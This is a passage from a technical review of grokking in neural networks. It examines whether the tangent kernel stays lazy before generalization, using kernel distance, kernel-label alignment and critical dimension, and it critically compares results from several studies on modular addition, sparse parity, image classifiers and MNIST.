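Kumar and colleagues call the first part variance error. It depends on the trace of M, which is the mean squared length of the weight vectors, and it vanishes when the quadratic part of the output has the right overall size. The second part, misalignment error, vanishes only when M also points in the right direction. The last part is the power in linear modes. Any linear function the network has learned adds to the test loss because the target has no linear part.

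In their experiments, Kumar and colleagues subtract the network's initial output from its current output, which keeps training stable when α is large. The formula then holds if w̄ and M stand for changes from their initial values. Zero test loss requires w̄ to return to its starting value and M to change by ββᵀ/(αε). If β is scaled so that |β|² = D, the test loss starts at 0.75, of which 0.25 is variance error and 0.5 is misalignment error.

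### From memorization to generalization

The run that Kumar and colleagues break down in this way used plain gradient descent without weight decay. At each step, gradient descent moves wᵢ in proportion to

Σ_μ (y_μ − f_μ)(1 + ε wᵢ · x_μ) x_μ

where μ runs over the training examples. The part without ε is the same for every unit, so it moves all the weight vectors together and changes w̄. With unlimited data this common push would average to zero at the start, because the target is equally large at x and −x. In a finite training set, some chance correlation between the labels and the inputs remains, and the network fits it with a linear function. Training loss falls, and test loss rises because of the power in linear modes.

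The part with ε acts differently on each unit and changes M more slowly. The data stretch the weight vectors faster along β than along other directions. For small α and plentiful data, components along β grow at the rate 3ε/2 and all others at ε/2, according to *Asymptotic Dynamics for Delayed Feature Learning in a Toy Model* (Bordelon, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), which solves the training dynamics of the same model.

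In the run, M began to turn toward β after about 1,000 to 2,000 epochs. The misalignment error and the power in linear modes then fell. Once the quadratic part of the output accounts for the labels, the leftover linear function is an error on the training set, so gradient descent removes it. Test loss fell several thousand epochs into training, well after training loss.

Whether this second stage succeeds depends on the size of the training set. With 50 examples, the power in linear modes stayed high and the network did worse than random guessing on test inputs. With 120 examples, the power rose and then fell, which produced grokking. With 500, it stayed low throughout, and training and test loss fell together. The solution by Bordelon and colleagues fits this pattern. When the number of examples is γ times the input dimension, the gap between test and training loss shrinks roughly in proportion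 to 1/γ once γ is large. However, they checked their predicted losses against networks with only two hidden units, which do not start with the kernel K₀ above. Their result explains the delay but does not show that the network begins in the lazy regime.

### What the kernel measures register

To get the numerator of alignment over the whole distribution of test inputs, one averages y(x)K(x, x′)y(x′) over pairs of inputs. The terms x · x′ and w̄ · (x + x′) drop out because the target is the same at x and −x. Up to a constant, what remains is

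ε²|β|² (|β|² Tr M + 8 βᵀMβ) / D⁴

The quantity βᵀMβ is the average over the units of (wᵢ · β)², so it measures how strongly the weights point along the target direction. It also appears in the misalignment error, where

‖αεM − ββᵀ‖² = α²ε²‖M‖² − 2αε βᵀMβ + |β|⁴

Increasing βᵀMβ raises the numerator of alignment. It also lowers the misalignment error until M overshoots the target. Alignment and generalization therefore improve together by construction in this model.

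Kumar and colleagues plotted alignment on test inputs over 100,000 epochs of a grokking run, again with plain gradient descent and no regularization. Both alignment and the weight norm rose, with alignment staying between roughly 0.012 and 0.020. When they added momentum to the optimizer, the loss curves became bumpier, but the order of events was the same.

These alignments are very low for a network that has learned its task, because the term x · x′ stays in the kernel throughout training and makes up most of its norm. To see how little the other terms add, we can put α = 0.5 and ε = 0.05, the values in one of Bordelon and colleagues' runs, into the formulas, with D = 100 and |β|² = D. We assume that M moves straight from the identity toward its final value while w̄ stays at zero.

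| Share of the target learned | Test loss | Alignment | Relative Frobenius distance | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.750 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.735 | 0.0004 | 0.001 | below 0.00001 |
| 10% | 0.608 | 0.0031 | 0.010 | 0.00005 |
| 50% | 0.188 | 0.0151 | 0.052 | 0.0013 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.0299 | 0.104 | 0.0054 |

Alignment grows more than 300-fold, but the cosine distance ends at about 0.005. Someone looking only at cosine distance would call this network lazy, even though it has learned exactly the feature the task requires.

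Kernel distance can also grow while the network is only memorizing. If the linear function learned early adds 0.25 to the test loss, the term ε w̄ · (x + x′) moves the kernel by a relative Frobenius distance of about 0.07, roughly 70% of the distance at full generalization. In high dimensions, this proportion depends only on how much the linear function adds to the test loss, not on α or ε. Alignment barely changes, because w̄ drops out of its numerator. An early increase in kernel distance may therefore be unrelated to learning the target, even in the model that best illustrates the lazy-to-rich hypothesis.

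The alignments in the table are averages over all possible inputs, but Kumar and colleagues computed theirs on a finite test set, where the diagonal of the kernel matrix adds to the alignment. For 1,000 test inputs and D = 100, the diagonal would contribute about 0.0095, about a hundred times the true initial alignment. This could explain much of the starting value of their measured curve, and it would also hide the small early increases in the table.

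### Does the model support early warning?

The model explains why alignment and test loss should move together, but for the same reason it is weak evidence that alignment can forecast generalization. Since w̄ and M are the linear and quadratic coefficients of the network's function, the function determines them, and they determine the kernel. Two such networks with the same α and ε that compute the same function must therefore have the same kernel, up to the constant factor. The kernel contains no information that one could not get from the outputs. A network that reached zero test loss lazily, with plenty of data, would end with the same kernel as one that grokked from the same starting point.

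Alignment does not lead the test loss in the table either. When the network has learned 10% of the target, alignment has risen by about 10% of its total increase, but the test loss has already fallen by 19%. Alignment could still lead the test loss in a real run, because the power in linear modes can hide progress in M. If w̄ is still growing as M begins to turn, the two changes partly cancel in the test loss. Plotting the three parts of the loss separately would reveal this progress as well as alignment does, and computing alignment on test inputs already requires the labels needed for the test loss.

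There is one case where the weights do change well before the loss. For small α, Bordelon and colleagues show that each unit's overlap with β grows exponentially from a tiny initial value, and that the loss begins to drop only after a time of about

(2/3ε) ln(1/(αA₀))

where A₀ is the initial overlap. Tracking the overlap would give a long warning, but one would need to know β in advance. Small α is also the setting in which training and test loss fall together, so the warning would be of learning in general and not of a late jump in generalization. When ε is small and grokking is more pronounced, they expect the overlap to decrease before it increases. A measure that tracks the overlap could then move the wrong way first.

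### What does not carry over

Training the readout breaks the exact link between function and kernel. If unit i has readout weight vᵢ, the output depends on averages weighted by vᵢ, while the part of the kernel that comes from the hidden weights depends on averages weighted by vᵢ². Networks with the same outputs can therefore have different kernels. Kumar and colleagues found the same sequence in such a network, with a linear fit first and alignment later. The link is weaker still in deeper networks, because their hidden features depend on several layers of weights.

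Because the readout is fixed in this model, the tangent kernel does not include the last-layer kernel, and every change comes from the hidden weights. The model therefore leaves out the part of the kernel that Chou and colleagues, for example, measured.

The algebra also depends on the quadratic target. Kumar and colleagues replaced it with polynomials of degree three and four, changed the activation to match, and still got grokking. The output then depends on third or fourth moments of the weights, so w̄ and M no longer determine the test loss.

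Classification differs from this model in more basic ways. The three-part formula relies on squared loss and Gaussian inputs. With cross-entropy, a network that already classifies every example correctly can keep lowering its loss by scaling up its outputs, without changing its accuracy. In modular addition, the inputs come from a finite table of symbols, and the labels do not depend on a single direction β that the weights could turn toward. The model gives no reason to expect test accuracy on such a task to rise at the same moment as alignment.

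Its account of timing also assumes plain gradient descent, in which the weights stop moving once the training errors vanish. With weight decay, w̄ and M can keep changing after that. When Kumar and colleagues used AdamW to train one network to imitate another, the linear approximation tracked the trained network only until the loss had halved.

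## Does the kernel stay near its starting point until test accuracy rises?

For modular addition and image classification, no simple formula links the kernel to the test loss, so researchers have to measure when the kernel moves. Mohamadi and colleagues found that the kernel barely moved before their networks had fitted the training data. Zheng, Daruwalla and colleagues (2024), in *Delays in generalization match delayed changes in representational geometry*, found that the kernel of image classifiers had moved significantly before test performance improved. These findings are compatible because the kernel can move during the plateau, after the network has fitted the training data but before test performance improves.

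### Measurements on modular addition

Mohamadi and colleagues mostly studied a network with one hidden layer, no biases and an activation that squares its input. If Q and R hold the weights for the two input symbols and V the output weights, the score for the answer c is

f_c(a, b) = Σₖ V_ck (Q_ka + R_kb)²

where k runs over the hidden units. They trained this network on two versions of the task. In the classification version, an example is a pair (a, b) and the network chooses among p answers. In the regression version, an example is a triple (a, b, c), and the network must output p if c is the correct remainder and 0 otherwise. They also trained a one-layer transformer on the classification version.

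| | Classification | Regression | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Cross-entropy | Squared | Cross-entropy |
| Optimizer | Gradient descent with steps of fixed length | Plain gradient descent | AdamW |
| Learning rate | 10 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Regularization | 10⁻²⁰ times the largest weight | 10⁻⁴ times the largest weight | Weight decay of 0.5 |
| Training examples | 2p^(5/3) out of p² | 2p^(9/4) out of p³ | 2p^(5/3) out of p² |
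| Top of the axis for kernel change | 60,000 | 30,000 | 2,500 |

Mohamadi and colleagues measure the kernel's change by the Frobenius distance ‖Kₜ − K₀‖, without dividing by ‖K₀‖. When the network has p outputs, they compute the kernel from the gradients of the first output only. For the regression task, they use 20,000 random examples.

In all three experiments, the kernel changed negligibly until the network fitted the training data, and then changed a lot. In the regression run, the change was orders of magnitude larger after the fit than before. Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that the initial overfitting happens roughly in the kernel regime, their name for lazy training.

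They plot the kernel's change alongside training and test accuracy, but their conclusions give its timing only relative to when the network fits the training data. They treat everything after that point as one period, so a large change in it could come during the plateau in test accuracy, during the rise or after it. With cross-entropy loss, some of the change may well come after the rise, because the weights can keep growing once every answer is correct.

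### How small is a negligible change?

The distance is not divided by ‖K₀‖, so "negligible" means small compared with the later change, but not necessarily compared with the initial kernel.

Mohamadi and colleagues derive a formula for the expected initial kernel, which gives a rough estimate of its norm. With PyTorch's default initialization and h hidden units, the expected kernel entry for two input pairs that share no symbol is h/(9p²). For p = 113 and h = 4p = 452, using the ratio of width to p that they report for regression, the entry is about 0.004. The classification task has about 5,280 training examples at this p, so ‖K₀‖ is about 21. On an axis that runs to 60,000, a change as large as the initial kernel would raise the curve by less than a thousandth of the plot's height.

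The size of the change relative to the initial kernel depends heavily on the initial weights. In this network the kernel grows with the fourth power of the weights, so initial weights ten times as large would give a ‖K₀‖ of about 210,000, and a change of 60,000 would be less than a third of that. The same curve could therefore mean that the kernel grew thousands of times over or that it changed only moderately.

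The settings in the appendix suggest that the kernel changed a lot early in training. In the classification runs, each update divides the gradient by its length and multiplies it by 10, so every step moves the weights by a distance of 10. Under the default initialization, the weight vector has a length of only about 14. Unless the plotted run started from much larger weights, the kernel is very unlikely to have stayed close to K₀ in relative terms for long. The measurements show that most of the absolute change came after the network fit the training data, but they don't establish that the network memorized the data as a fixed-kernel method would.

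Theory does not settle whether K₀ could have fit the training set. For the regression task with p = 113, Mohamadi and colleagues' guarantee that it can requires more than 300,000 hidden units. They also proved that some sets of labels would be impossible to fit with fewer than about 250 units. A network of width 4p has 452, so neither result applies.

### Why a fixed kernel fails at modular addition

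There is firmer evidence that the kernel has to change at some point. The lower bound of Mohamadi and colleagues applies to any learning method with two properties:

- It chooses a kernel K before seeing the data, possibly at random, and predicts with f(x) = Σᵢ λᵢ K(x, xᵢ), a weighted sum over the training examples. The coefficients λᵢ may depend on the data in any way.
- It is permutation-equivariant. If someone renames the symbols for a, b and c throughout the training data, the method makes the same predictions under the new names.

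Regression with K₀ uses a kernel chosen in advance, and it is permutation-equivariant because random initial weights do not favor any symbol. Training the full network with gradient descent or Adam is also permutation-equivariant, and the network can still generalize, so the obstacle is the combination of symmetry with a kernel chosen in advance. The theorem could not hold if the kernel could be chosen after training, since any trained predictor Ψ counts as a kernel method with the kernel Ψ(x)Ψ(x′).

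The proof represents the addition table as a vector ψ with one entry for each triple (a, b, c). The entry is 1 if c is the correct remainder and 0 otherwise. Of the p³ entries, p² are 1, so the squared length of ψ is p². Renaming the symbols produces many other tables of this kind. Because the method is equivariant, its average error on the true table equals its average error over all the renamed ones.

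Once the kernel and the n training inputs are fixed, every prediction is a combination of the n functions K(·, xᵢ), and the labels only determine which combination the method uses. The method must therefore approximate all the renamed tables using functions from the same n-dimensional space.

This space can cover only a small part of them. All the tables have the same average entry, 1/p, and this common part accounts for a fraction 1/p of their squared length. The rest points in almost every direction equally. On average, a single direction captures at most e^(2/(p−1))/p of a table's squared length of p². Adding up n such directions gives

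error / p² ≥ 1 − 1/p − s·e^(2/(p−1))

Here the error is the squared error summed over all triples, and p² is the error of always answering zero. The training set contains a fraction s of all possible examples, where s = n/p³ for regression. In classification, each pair supplies the answers for p triples, so s = n/p².

A lookup table that stores the training examples and outputs zero everywhere else has a relative error of 1 − s. For large p, the bound is also close to 1 − s, so no method of this kind can do much better than the lookup table on squared loss.

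For p = 113, Mohamadi and colleagues trained on about 41% of the pairs in their classification runs. If regression with K₀ fits those pairs exactly, its squared error on the unseen pairs must be at least 97% of the error from always answering zero. This bound is 99% for the regression task, where the training set contains about 6% of the triples, and 96% for the runs of Pracher and colleagues, who trained on half of the pairs for p = 97. If any of these networks reaches a low test loss, its predictions cannot come from regression with K₀, and its kernel must have changed.

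The bound does not cover every case of grokking on this task. In the run without weight decay that Kumar and colleagues use as a counterexample to weight-norm theories, p is 23 and the training set contains 90% of the pairs. With these values, the right-hand side of the inequality is slightly negative, so the theorem does not imply that the kernel must change.

A more serious limitation is that the theorem concerns squared loss, while most studies date grokking by accuracy. Suppose a method's scores equal the correct table plus random errors between −0.4 and 0.4. The correct answer always scores at least 0.6 and every wrong answer at most 0.4, so accuracy is perfect. But the small errors on the p − 1 wrong answers add up. For p = 113, even after the best rescaling, the squared error is about 86% of the error from scoring every answer zero. The bound for a training share of 41% therefore does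 not exclude perfect accuracy. Mohamadi and colleagues leave a bound on classification error as an open problem.

The theorem also does not establish when the kernel changes or how far it must move. It compares a fixed-kernel method with a finished network, whose kernel could have moved away from K₀ at step 10, halfway through the plateau or at grokking onset. Once the labels have influenced the kernel even slightly, the theorem no longer applies to it. In the conference version of their paper, Mohamadi and colleagues say that they do not know when the network leaves the kernel regime. As for distance, a cosine distance of about 0.005 was enough for the polynomial model to learn the target completely.

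### Image classifiers

Zheng and colleagues found that in image classifiers that grokked, the kernel had changed significantly from its initial state before grokking onset. They had expected this change to coincide with the rise in test performance, as the lazy-to-rich account suggests. They take the earlier change as a sign that rich learning precedes generalization.

Their result contradicts the strict reading of the lazy-to-rich hypothesis but does not rule out lazy memorization. They compare the kernel's change with the rise in test performance, not with the training fit, so the kernel may have stayed near K₀ until the network had fitted the training images.

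They found a closer match in a different measure, manifold capacity. In a network's feature space, the images of one class form a cloud of points. Manifold capacity is the number of clouds per feature dimension that a linear classifier can separate, and it is higher when the clouds are compact and far apart. Capacity rose rapidly at grokking onset, and other measures of the clouds' geometry improved with it. The sharp transition was absent when test performance improved without a delay.

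Capacity depends on which images belong to the same class, whereas kernel distance does not involve the labels. This could explain why they change at different times. Early in training, the kernel could be changing in ways that help the network memorize particular images, or in ways unrelated to the classes. In the four-point example, a kernel that learned the wrong grouping moved exactly as far as one that learned the right grouping.

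If the features of test images form well-separated clouds, a classifier can use them to label those images correctly. Capacity measured on test images is therefore nearly a measure of generalization, which makes its close match with test performance less surprising. The rise in capacity at onset describes the improvement in terms of features, but it doesn't explain why the improvement came so late.

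### A transformer that leaves its linear approximation early

Kumar and colleagues tested for lazy training by comparing a network's loss with that of its linear approximation around the initial weights. They did not measure the kernel.

They applied the test to the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues had used to study modular addition, trained with AdamW and cross-entropy loss. The two losses separated quickly, but the network still grokked.

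Kumar and colleagues attribute the early departure to weight decay. A lazy network has to coordinate its weight changes so that the kernel stays the same, but weight decay shrinks every weight regardless of its role. They also note a large increase in the weight norm at the same early stage. Weight decay cannot cause this increase, and they suggest it may come from the adaptive optimizer. They did not repeat the comparison without weight decay or with a different optimizer, so they tested neither explanation.

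Kumar and colleagues varied weight decay and the output scale α to see how each affected the delay before grokking. With α = 0.5 and weight decay of 1, the transformer grokked after a long delay. Raising weight decay to 5 removed the delay, and then raising α to 1.4 with weight decay still at 5 restored it. They interpret this as a competition between weight decay, which pushes the network out of the lazy regime, and α, which keeps it there. But they inferred this from the loss curves and did not measure the kernel. Singh and colleagues later showed that the effect of α can reverse depending on the rule for setting the learning rate.

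A network can also depart from the linear approximation around its initial weights without learning features. Suppose a network's output grows with the cube of its weights, as in the quadratic network above, and every weight doubles. The output becomes eight times as large, while the linear approximation predicts only a factor of four. The doubling multiplies the whole kernel by 16, so the cosine distance is still zero. An early departure from the linear approximation could therefore come from a change of scale alone.

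Mohamadi and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from a very similar experiment. They also trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition with AdamW and cross-entropy loss, but found that its kernel changed little before the model fit the training data. Their theory does not predict this result because, as they acknowledge, training with AdamW is not known to behave like a kernel method early on.

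The two results need not conflict. If the kernel changed by about ‖K₀‖ before the fit and by hundreds of times that amount afterwards, the linear approximation would fail early, but the plot of ‖Kₜ − K₀‖ would look flat until after the fit.

### What could explain the different answers?

| Study | Network and task | Measure | Affected by overall scale? | Reported timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohamadi and colleagues | Quadratic network and one-layer transformer, modular addition | Frobenius distance, not normalized | Yes | Little change before the training fit, large change after |
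| Kumar and colleagues | One-layer transformer, modular addition | Gap between the losses of the network and its linear approximation | Yes | Gap opens early in training |
| Zheng and colleagues | Image classifiers | Kernel's deviation from its initial state | No, if cosine distance | Significant change before test performance improves |
| Pracher and colleagues | ReLU network, modular addition | Changes in a normalized kernel averaged by label | No | Change continues after training accuracy levels off |

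Chou and colleagues describe the measure in the study by Zheng and colleagues as the cosine distance, which ignores the kernel's scale. That alone cannot explain why the study found earlier movement, because when the cosine distance shows a substantial change, the relative Frobenius distance ‖Kₜ − K₀‖/‖K₀‖ must show one too. If the cosine distance is d, the relative Frobenius distance is at least √(2d − d²), whatever happens to the kernel's norm. For example, a cosine distance of 0.2 requires a relative Frobenius distance of at least 0.6.

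Not dividing by ‖K₀‖ can explain the difference. In the example with ‖K₀‖ = 21, a relative distance of 0.6 is an absolute distance of about 13, which is far too small to see on an axis that runs to 60,000. Growth in the weight norm also inflates the later values, which makes the early part of the curve look even flatter.

**Initialization and weight decay.** There is a proof that both can determine how long the lazy phase lasts. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023) analyzes networks whose initial weights are a fixed vector multiplied by a large number α, which here scales the weights and not the output. With weight decay λ, training stays in the kernel regime until shortly before the time

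(1/λ) log α

and then makes a sharp transition. On its own, weight decay shrinks the weights in proportion to e^(−λt), so this is roughly how long it takes to bring weights of size α down to ordinary size. Halving λ doubles the time, and so does raising α from 10 to 100.

In this setting, the measured change in the kernel depends heavily on the distance formula. If the weights of the quadratic network halve in size but keep their direction, the kernel shrinks to a sixteenth of its initial size. The relative Frobenius distance is then 0.94, while the cosine distance is zero. A raw distance would suggest a large change in a network that is still in the kernel regime.

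Mohamadi and colleagues found that smaller initial weights slowed training but reduced the gap between the training and test accuracy curves, and could remove it entirely. Their explanation is that small weights have to grow considerably before the network can fit the data, so the network leaves the kernel regime before it overfits. They did not report kernel curves for the different initial scales, so the experiment does not show whether the scale changes the order of events.

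**The loss and what remains of the error.** In their 2026 study, Pracher and colleagues explain how the kernel can go on changing after the fit. They consider squared loss with weight decay λ in networks whose output is multiplied by c^D when every weight is multiplied by c. For such a network, weight decay keeps pulling the outputs toward zero, so the training error never vanishes completely. If the kernel is approximately fixed, the part of the target along an eigenvector with eigenvalue Λ keeps a fraction

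Dλ / (Λ + Dλ)

of its original error, with λ measured in units that absorb the normalization of the loss. When Λ is 99 times Dλ, 1% of the error remains. When the two are equal, half remains. The largest fractions therefore remain in the directions that the kernel represents worst, and this error can continue to change the kernel even after training accuracy has reached 100%.

Their measurements are consistent with this. They trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases on addition modulo 97, averaged the kernel entries by label, and normalized the result to remove the effect of overall growth. The normalized kernel kept changing between updates 3,000 and 20,000, and for much of that time training accuracy had already leveled off. This is clearer evidence that the kernel changed after the fit than a raw Frobenius distance would give, because overall growth alone could not produce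 it. But without the distance from K₀ at the moment of the fit, we can't tell whether the network had memorized lazily.

The theory also predicts that the delay is inversely proportional to the learning rate times the weight decay. Pracher and colleagues confirmed this for addition modulo 23 on an 84-by-90 grid of settings, measuring the delay by the first update at which held-out accuracy reached 10%. They caution that this result does not establish feature learning, because others have derived the same dependence for linear models, whose kernels cannot change.

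The studies also differ in task, architecture and optimizer. Classifying images may require different features from modular addition, and under AdamW the outputs change according to a different kernel from the one the studies measure. No one has yet shown that any of these differences changes the order of events, because no study varies one of them while tracking normalized kernel distance, training fit and the rise in test accuracy.

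## Does the kernel align with the labels before test accuracy rises?

Measuring the kernel's alignment with the labels separately on training and test inputs is a more direct way to check whether its early movement contributes to generalization, which kernel distance can't show. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou and colleagues tracked this alignment on three algorithmic tasks. Before grokking onset, the networks' features grouped the training inputs by label much better than the test inputs, and the difference shrank as test accuracy rose.

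### Encoder and readout

Chou and colleagues split each network into an encoder, which turns the input into the last hidden features, and a readout, which turns those features into scores.

*Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022) had already given the two parts separate learning rates, one for the representation and one for the decoder that takes it as input. In a tiny addition task, making the decoder learn ten times more slowly than the representation led to better-structured representations than making it learn ten times faster. Chou and colleagues instead measure how both parts develop during one run.

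Their alignment measure is the CKA between the labels and the last-layer kernel. This kernel leaves out the gradients of the hidden layers, so it could stay constant while the full tangent kernel changed. It is still a good test of whether the features stay fixed, because fixed features would keep alignment at its initial value on both training and test inputs. If alignment changes by a, the cosine distance between the old and new centered kernels is at least a²/2. For example, a rise of 0.3 requires a distance of at least 0.045.

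### The tasks and their controls

The modular addition task uses p = 113 and includes each pair of different numbers once, regardless of order. This gives 6,328 pairs, 56 for each answer.

In permutation composition, the input is an ordered pair of permutations, or rearrangements, of five objects. The answer is the single permutation that has the same effect as doing one and then the other. There are 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 pairs. Unlike in addition, the order matters. For example, swapping the first two letters of ABCDE and then the second and third gives BCADE, but doing the swaps in the opposite order gives CABDE.

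In sparse parity, the input is a list of 40 numbers, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of three of them. The three positions are the same in every example, but the network has to learn which they are. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla, in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, found that grokking on this task corresponds to the emergence of a small subnetwork that dominates the predictions.

A fixed kernel does badly on sparse parity for much the same reason as on modular addition. The 9,880 ways to choose the three positions give label functions that are all orthogonal to one another. With 1,200 examples, kernel regression can produce only functions from a 1,200-dimensional space. If the kernel treats all 40 positions alike, the average squared error must be at least 88% of the error from always predicting zero.

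Chou and colleagues trained a fully connected network (an MLP) and a one-block transformer on each task, with three random seeds per setting. The transformer trained on parity grokked with only one of its three seeds. For each setting, they also trained a control, changing the training recipe to remove the grokking delay.

| Task and network | Training examples, grokking | Training examples, control | Output scale, grokking | Output scale, control |
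|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition, MLP | 3,164 | 3,797 | 1 | 0.005 |
| Modular addition, transformer | 3,797 | 3,797 | 2 | 0.3 |
| Permutations, MLP | 6,000 | 10,800 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Permutations, transformer | 5,760 | 10,800 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Sparse parity, MLP | 1,200 | 5,000 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Sparse parity, transformer | 1,000 | 5,000 | 1 | 1 |

The output scale here multiplies the initial weights of the final layer. Only the modular addition transformer has a control with the same amount of training data, and that control uses a learning rate almost seven times higher than the grokking run. A difference between a grokking run and its control could therefore have several causes.

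Chou and colleagues date the training fit to the first epoch at which training accuracy reaches 99% and stays there for at least three checkpoints. They date grokking onset to the point where smoothed test accuracy passes 5% of its eventual maximum and stays above it for at least three checkpoints. For sparse parity, where guessing is right half the time, they use 60% accuracy instead. The late rise ends at 95% of the maximum. With 113 possible answers, 5% accuracy is more than five times the chance rate, so a network can show slight generalization before its recorded onset.

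### The alignment gap

The alignment gap is the alignment on training inputs minus the alignment on test inputs. In the permutation MLP, it was large and positive throughout the period before onset. It peaked at about the time training accuracy saturated, then fell toward zero as test accuracy completed its rise. In the other settings too, the average gap was typically largest between the training fit and onset. The gap was much smaller in the controls, even though the plots compare each stage's average gap with the largest gap the control reached at any time.

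The gap is a property of the encoder, because its formula uses only the features, not the readout weights. Chou and colleagues instead interpret a positive gap as a bias in the readout, whose updates favor the training examples.

This makes the gap stronger evidence against fixed features than their interpretation suggests. At initialization, the encoder has learned nothing from the labels, and the split into training and test inputs is random, so the gap should start near zero, apart from the effect of unequal sample sizes. If it is large by the time training accuracy saturates, the encoder must already have changed in response to the training labels. The permutation MLP did not memorize with its initial features. This matters for the theory of Pracher and colleagues, which treats the kernel as approximately fixed during the initial fit. That assumption may still hold in their setting, since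 they use squared loss and a different optimizer.

The features that develop during memorization seem to be useful mainly for the training inputs. In *Feature Learning Dynamics under Grokking in a Sparse Parity Task*, Sanguino Baustiste, Bachmann and colleagues similarly found that the tangent kernel's eigenfunctions provided spurious features during the overfitting phase.

Sample size could account for part of the difference between the grokking runs and the controls. For the permutation MLP, unequal sample sizes can shift the measured gap by about +0.02 in the grokking run and about −0.08 in the control, which has more training pairs and fewer test pairs. The +0.02 shift is unlikely to explain the peak in the grokking run, but the −0.08 shift could make the control's gap look smaller than it would with equal samples.

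A shrinking gap can mean that test alignment is rising or that training alignment is falling, so it doesn't show whether the kernel aligns with the test labels before onset. Chou and colleagues give indirect evidence that it does. They correlated changes in training alignment between consecutive checkpoints with changes in test alignment. The correlation was close to 1 in most settings, while the same correlation for accuracy or loss was often near zero or negative. So test alignment tended to move with training alignment, including during memorization.

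However, a correlation doesn't depend on the size of the changes. Test alignment could rise only a tenth as far as training alignment and still correlate with it perfectly. The correlation also dropped around onset, when it is most important to know how test alignment changes. Chou and colleagues do not report how much of the rise in test alignment comes before onset.

### Why alignment can fall while a network improves

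In the permutation MLP and the parity transformer, for example, Chou and colleagues found that alignment increased monotonically in some runs but not in others. They contrast this with the steady increase that Kumar and colleagues saw in polynomial regression. The two results are compatible because the polynomial model's readout is fixed, so its tangent kernel doesn't include the last-layer kernel.

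We also have reason to expect alignment to fall in some successful networks, because it is highest when all classes are equally far apart, and a network can classify perfectly without this. Suppose the encoder places the 113 answers of modular addition at equal distances around a circle, and all inputs with the same answer land on the same point. A linear readout can then classify every input correctly, because each answer's point lies farther in its own direction than any other point. But the centered alignment is only √(2/112), or about 0.13.

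By comparison, an encoder that makes each of 3,164 inputs similar only to itself has an alignment of about 0.19, although it has no information about any unseen pair. If a network went from this state to the circle, its features would go from useless to perfect while its alignment fell. If the answers are spread evenly over r dimensions instead of two, the alignment is √(r/112), so a trained network that uses fewer dimensions scores lower even if its accuracy is the same. A fall in alignment therefore does not necessarily mean that the features have become worse.

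### Critical dimension

To measure the encoder's progress, Chou and colleagues mainly use critical dimension. If one projects the clouds of features for two labels onto a few randomly chosen dimensions, a flat boundary may no longer be able to separate them. Critical dimension is roughly the smallest number of random dimensions that usually keeps them separable. If p(m) is the probability that they stay separable in m dimensions and N is the number of features, the exact definition is

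N_crit = Σₘ (1 − p(m)), with m running from 1 to N

When p(m) jumps from 0 to 1 at some value of m, the sum is close to that value. A lower critical dimension means the clouds are easier to separate.

Chou and colleagues compare the labels in pairs and use up to 30 points per label. By a result of Thomas Cover, 60 points with no structure are separable about half the time in 30 dimensions, so the critical dimension of unstructured features is about 30. If the points of each label shrink to a single point, the critical dimension is about 1.

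Manifold capacity rose rapidly at onset in the image classifiers of Zheng and colleagues. For pairs of labels, critical dimension is 2 divided by this capacity. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) proposed capacity as a measure of how much feature learning has occurred. Chou and colleagues repeated one of its experiments, training two-layer networks at five levels of richness. Test accuracy was nearly the same at all five levels. Ranking the levels by critical dimension gave the correct order throughout training, while ranking them by tangent kernel alignment gave the wrong order at later epochs.

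Critical dimension fell gradually in the grokking runs, and in the permutation MLP it fell during all four stages of training. Across the tasks and networks, roughly 20–80% of the total fall on training inputs came before onset, compared with roughly 5–50% on test inputs.

The figures for test inputs are more informative than those for training inputs, because an encoder can make the training clouds compact by memorizing which examples belong together, and this need not help with new inputs. At the upper end of the range, half of the improvement on test inputs came before test accuracy had visibly begun to rise. At the lower end, nearly all of it came later, which is close to what a strict lazy-to-rich transition would produce. The small early share in that case could reflect the slight generalization that can occur before test accuracy crosses the onset threshold.

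An early fall in critical dimension also doesn't mean that a good readout could already have generalized. Critical dimension is measured with random projections, so it depends on how many directions separate the clouds, while a trained readout needs only one. Chou and colleagues give the example of two elongated clouds lying side by side. If both become shorter along an irrelevant direction, critical dimension falls, but the best linear classifier's accuracy stays the same. Part of the early fall in the grokking runs could have come from the encoder removing such irrelevant variation.

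The same measure can also improve in different ways. The clouds became smaller and lower-dimensional in both MLPs and transformers. But in the MLPs, the centers of different clouds began to point in more similar directions, which makes the clouds harder to separate, while the clouds themselves spread in less similar directions. In the transformers, both changes went the other way. The paper is inconsistent about whether it helps when clouds spread in similar directions. The main text says both that this improves separability and that the MLPs benefited from the opposite change, and the appendix supports the second claim.

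### When the features get worse first

Chou and colleagues found a very different pattern on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, had induced grokking on MNIST by training on only 1,000 of the 60,000 images and enlarging the initial weights. Chou and colleagues repeated this with initial weights six times their usual size and trained for 200,000 epochs.

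They tracked the encoder with critical dimension and a linear probe, a new linear classifier trained on the frozen features. Before the late rise in test accuracy, the probe's accuracy fell and critical dimension increased, so the features were getting worse. The gap between training and test accuracy was also much larger for the network than for the probe, a sign that the network's own readout was overfitting. Test accuracy eventually reached only about 80%.

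Chou and colleagues call this spurious grokking. They attribute the delay to a badly adjusted readout on top of deteriorating features. When they used ordinary initial weights and 10,000 images, both the delay and the warning signs disappeared. They also note that a support vector machine can reach nearly 98% on MNIST, but they do not say whether it can do so with only the same 1,000 images, so the comparison may overstate how much the recipe harms learning.

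Large initial weights might damage the features by making the network's initial outputs very large. The usual argument that large weights make training lazy assumes that these outputs stay moderate, but multiplying all the weights of this three-layer network by six multiplies its initial outputs by 216. Early training must first cancel these random outputs, which can change the features in ways that have little to do with the digits. Lazy training requires the number κ to be small. Larger weights stop reducing κ once the initial outputs are much larger than the labels, because the distance the outputs must travel then grows as fast as the other terms shrink κ. Chou and colleagues did not test this explanation.

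Weight decay was also too weak to undo the enlargement. With the settings used, it would by itself shrink the weights by only about 18% over the whole run, although the gradient updates could shrink them further.

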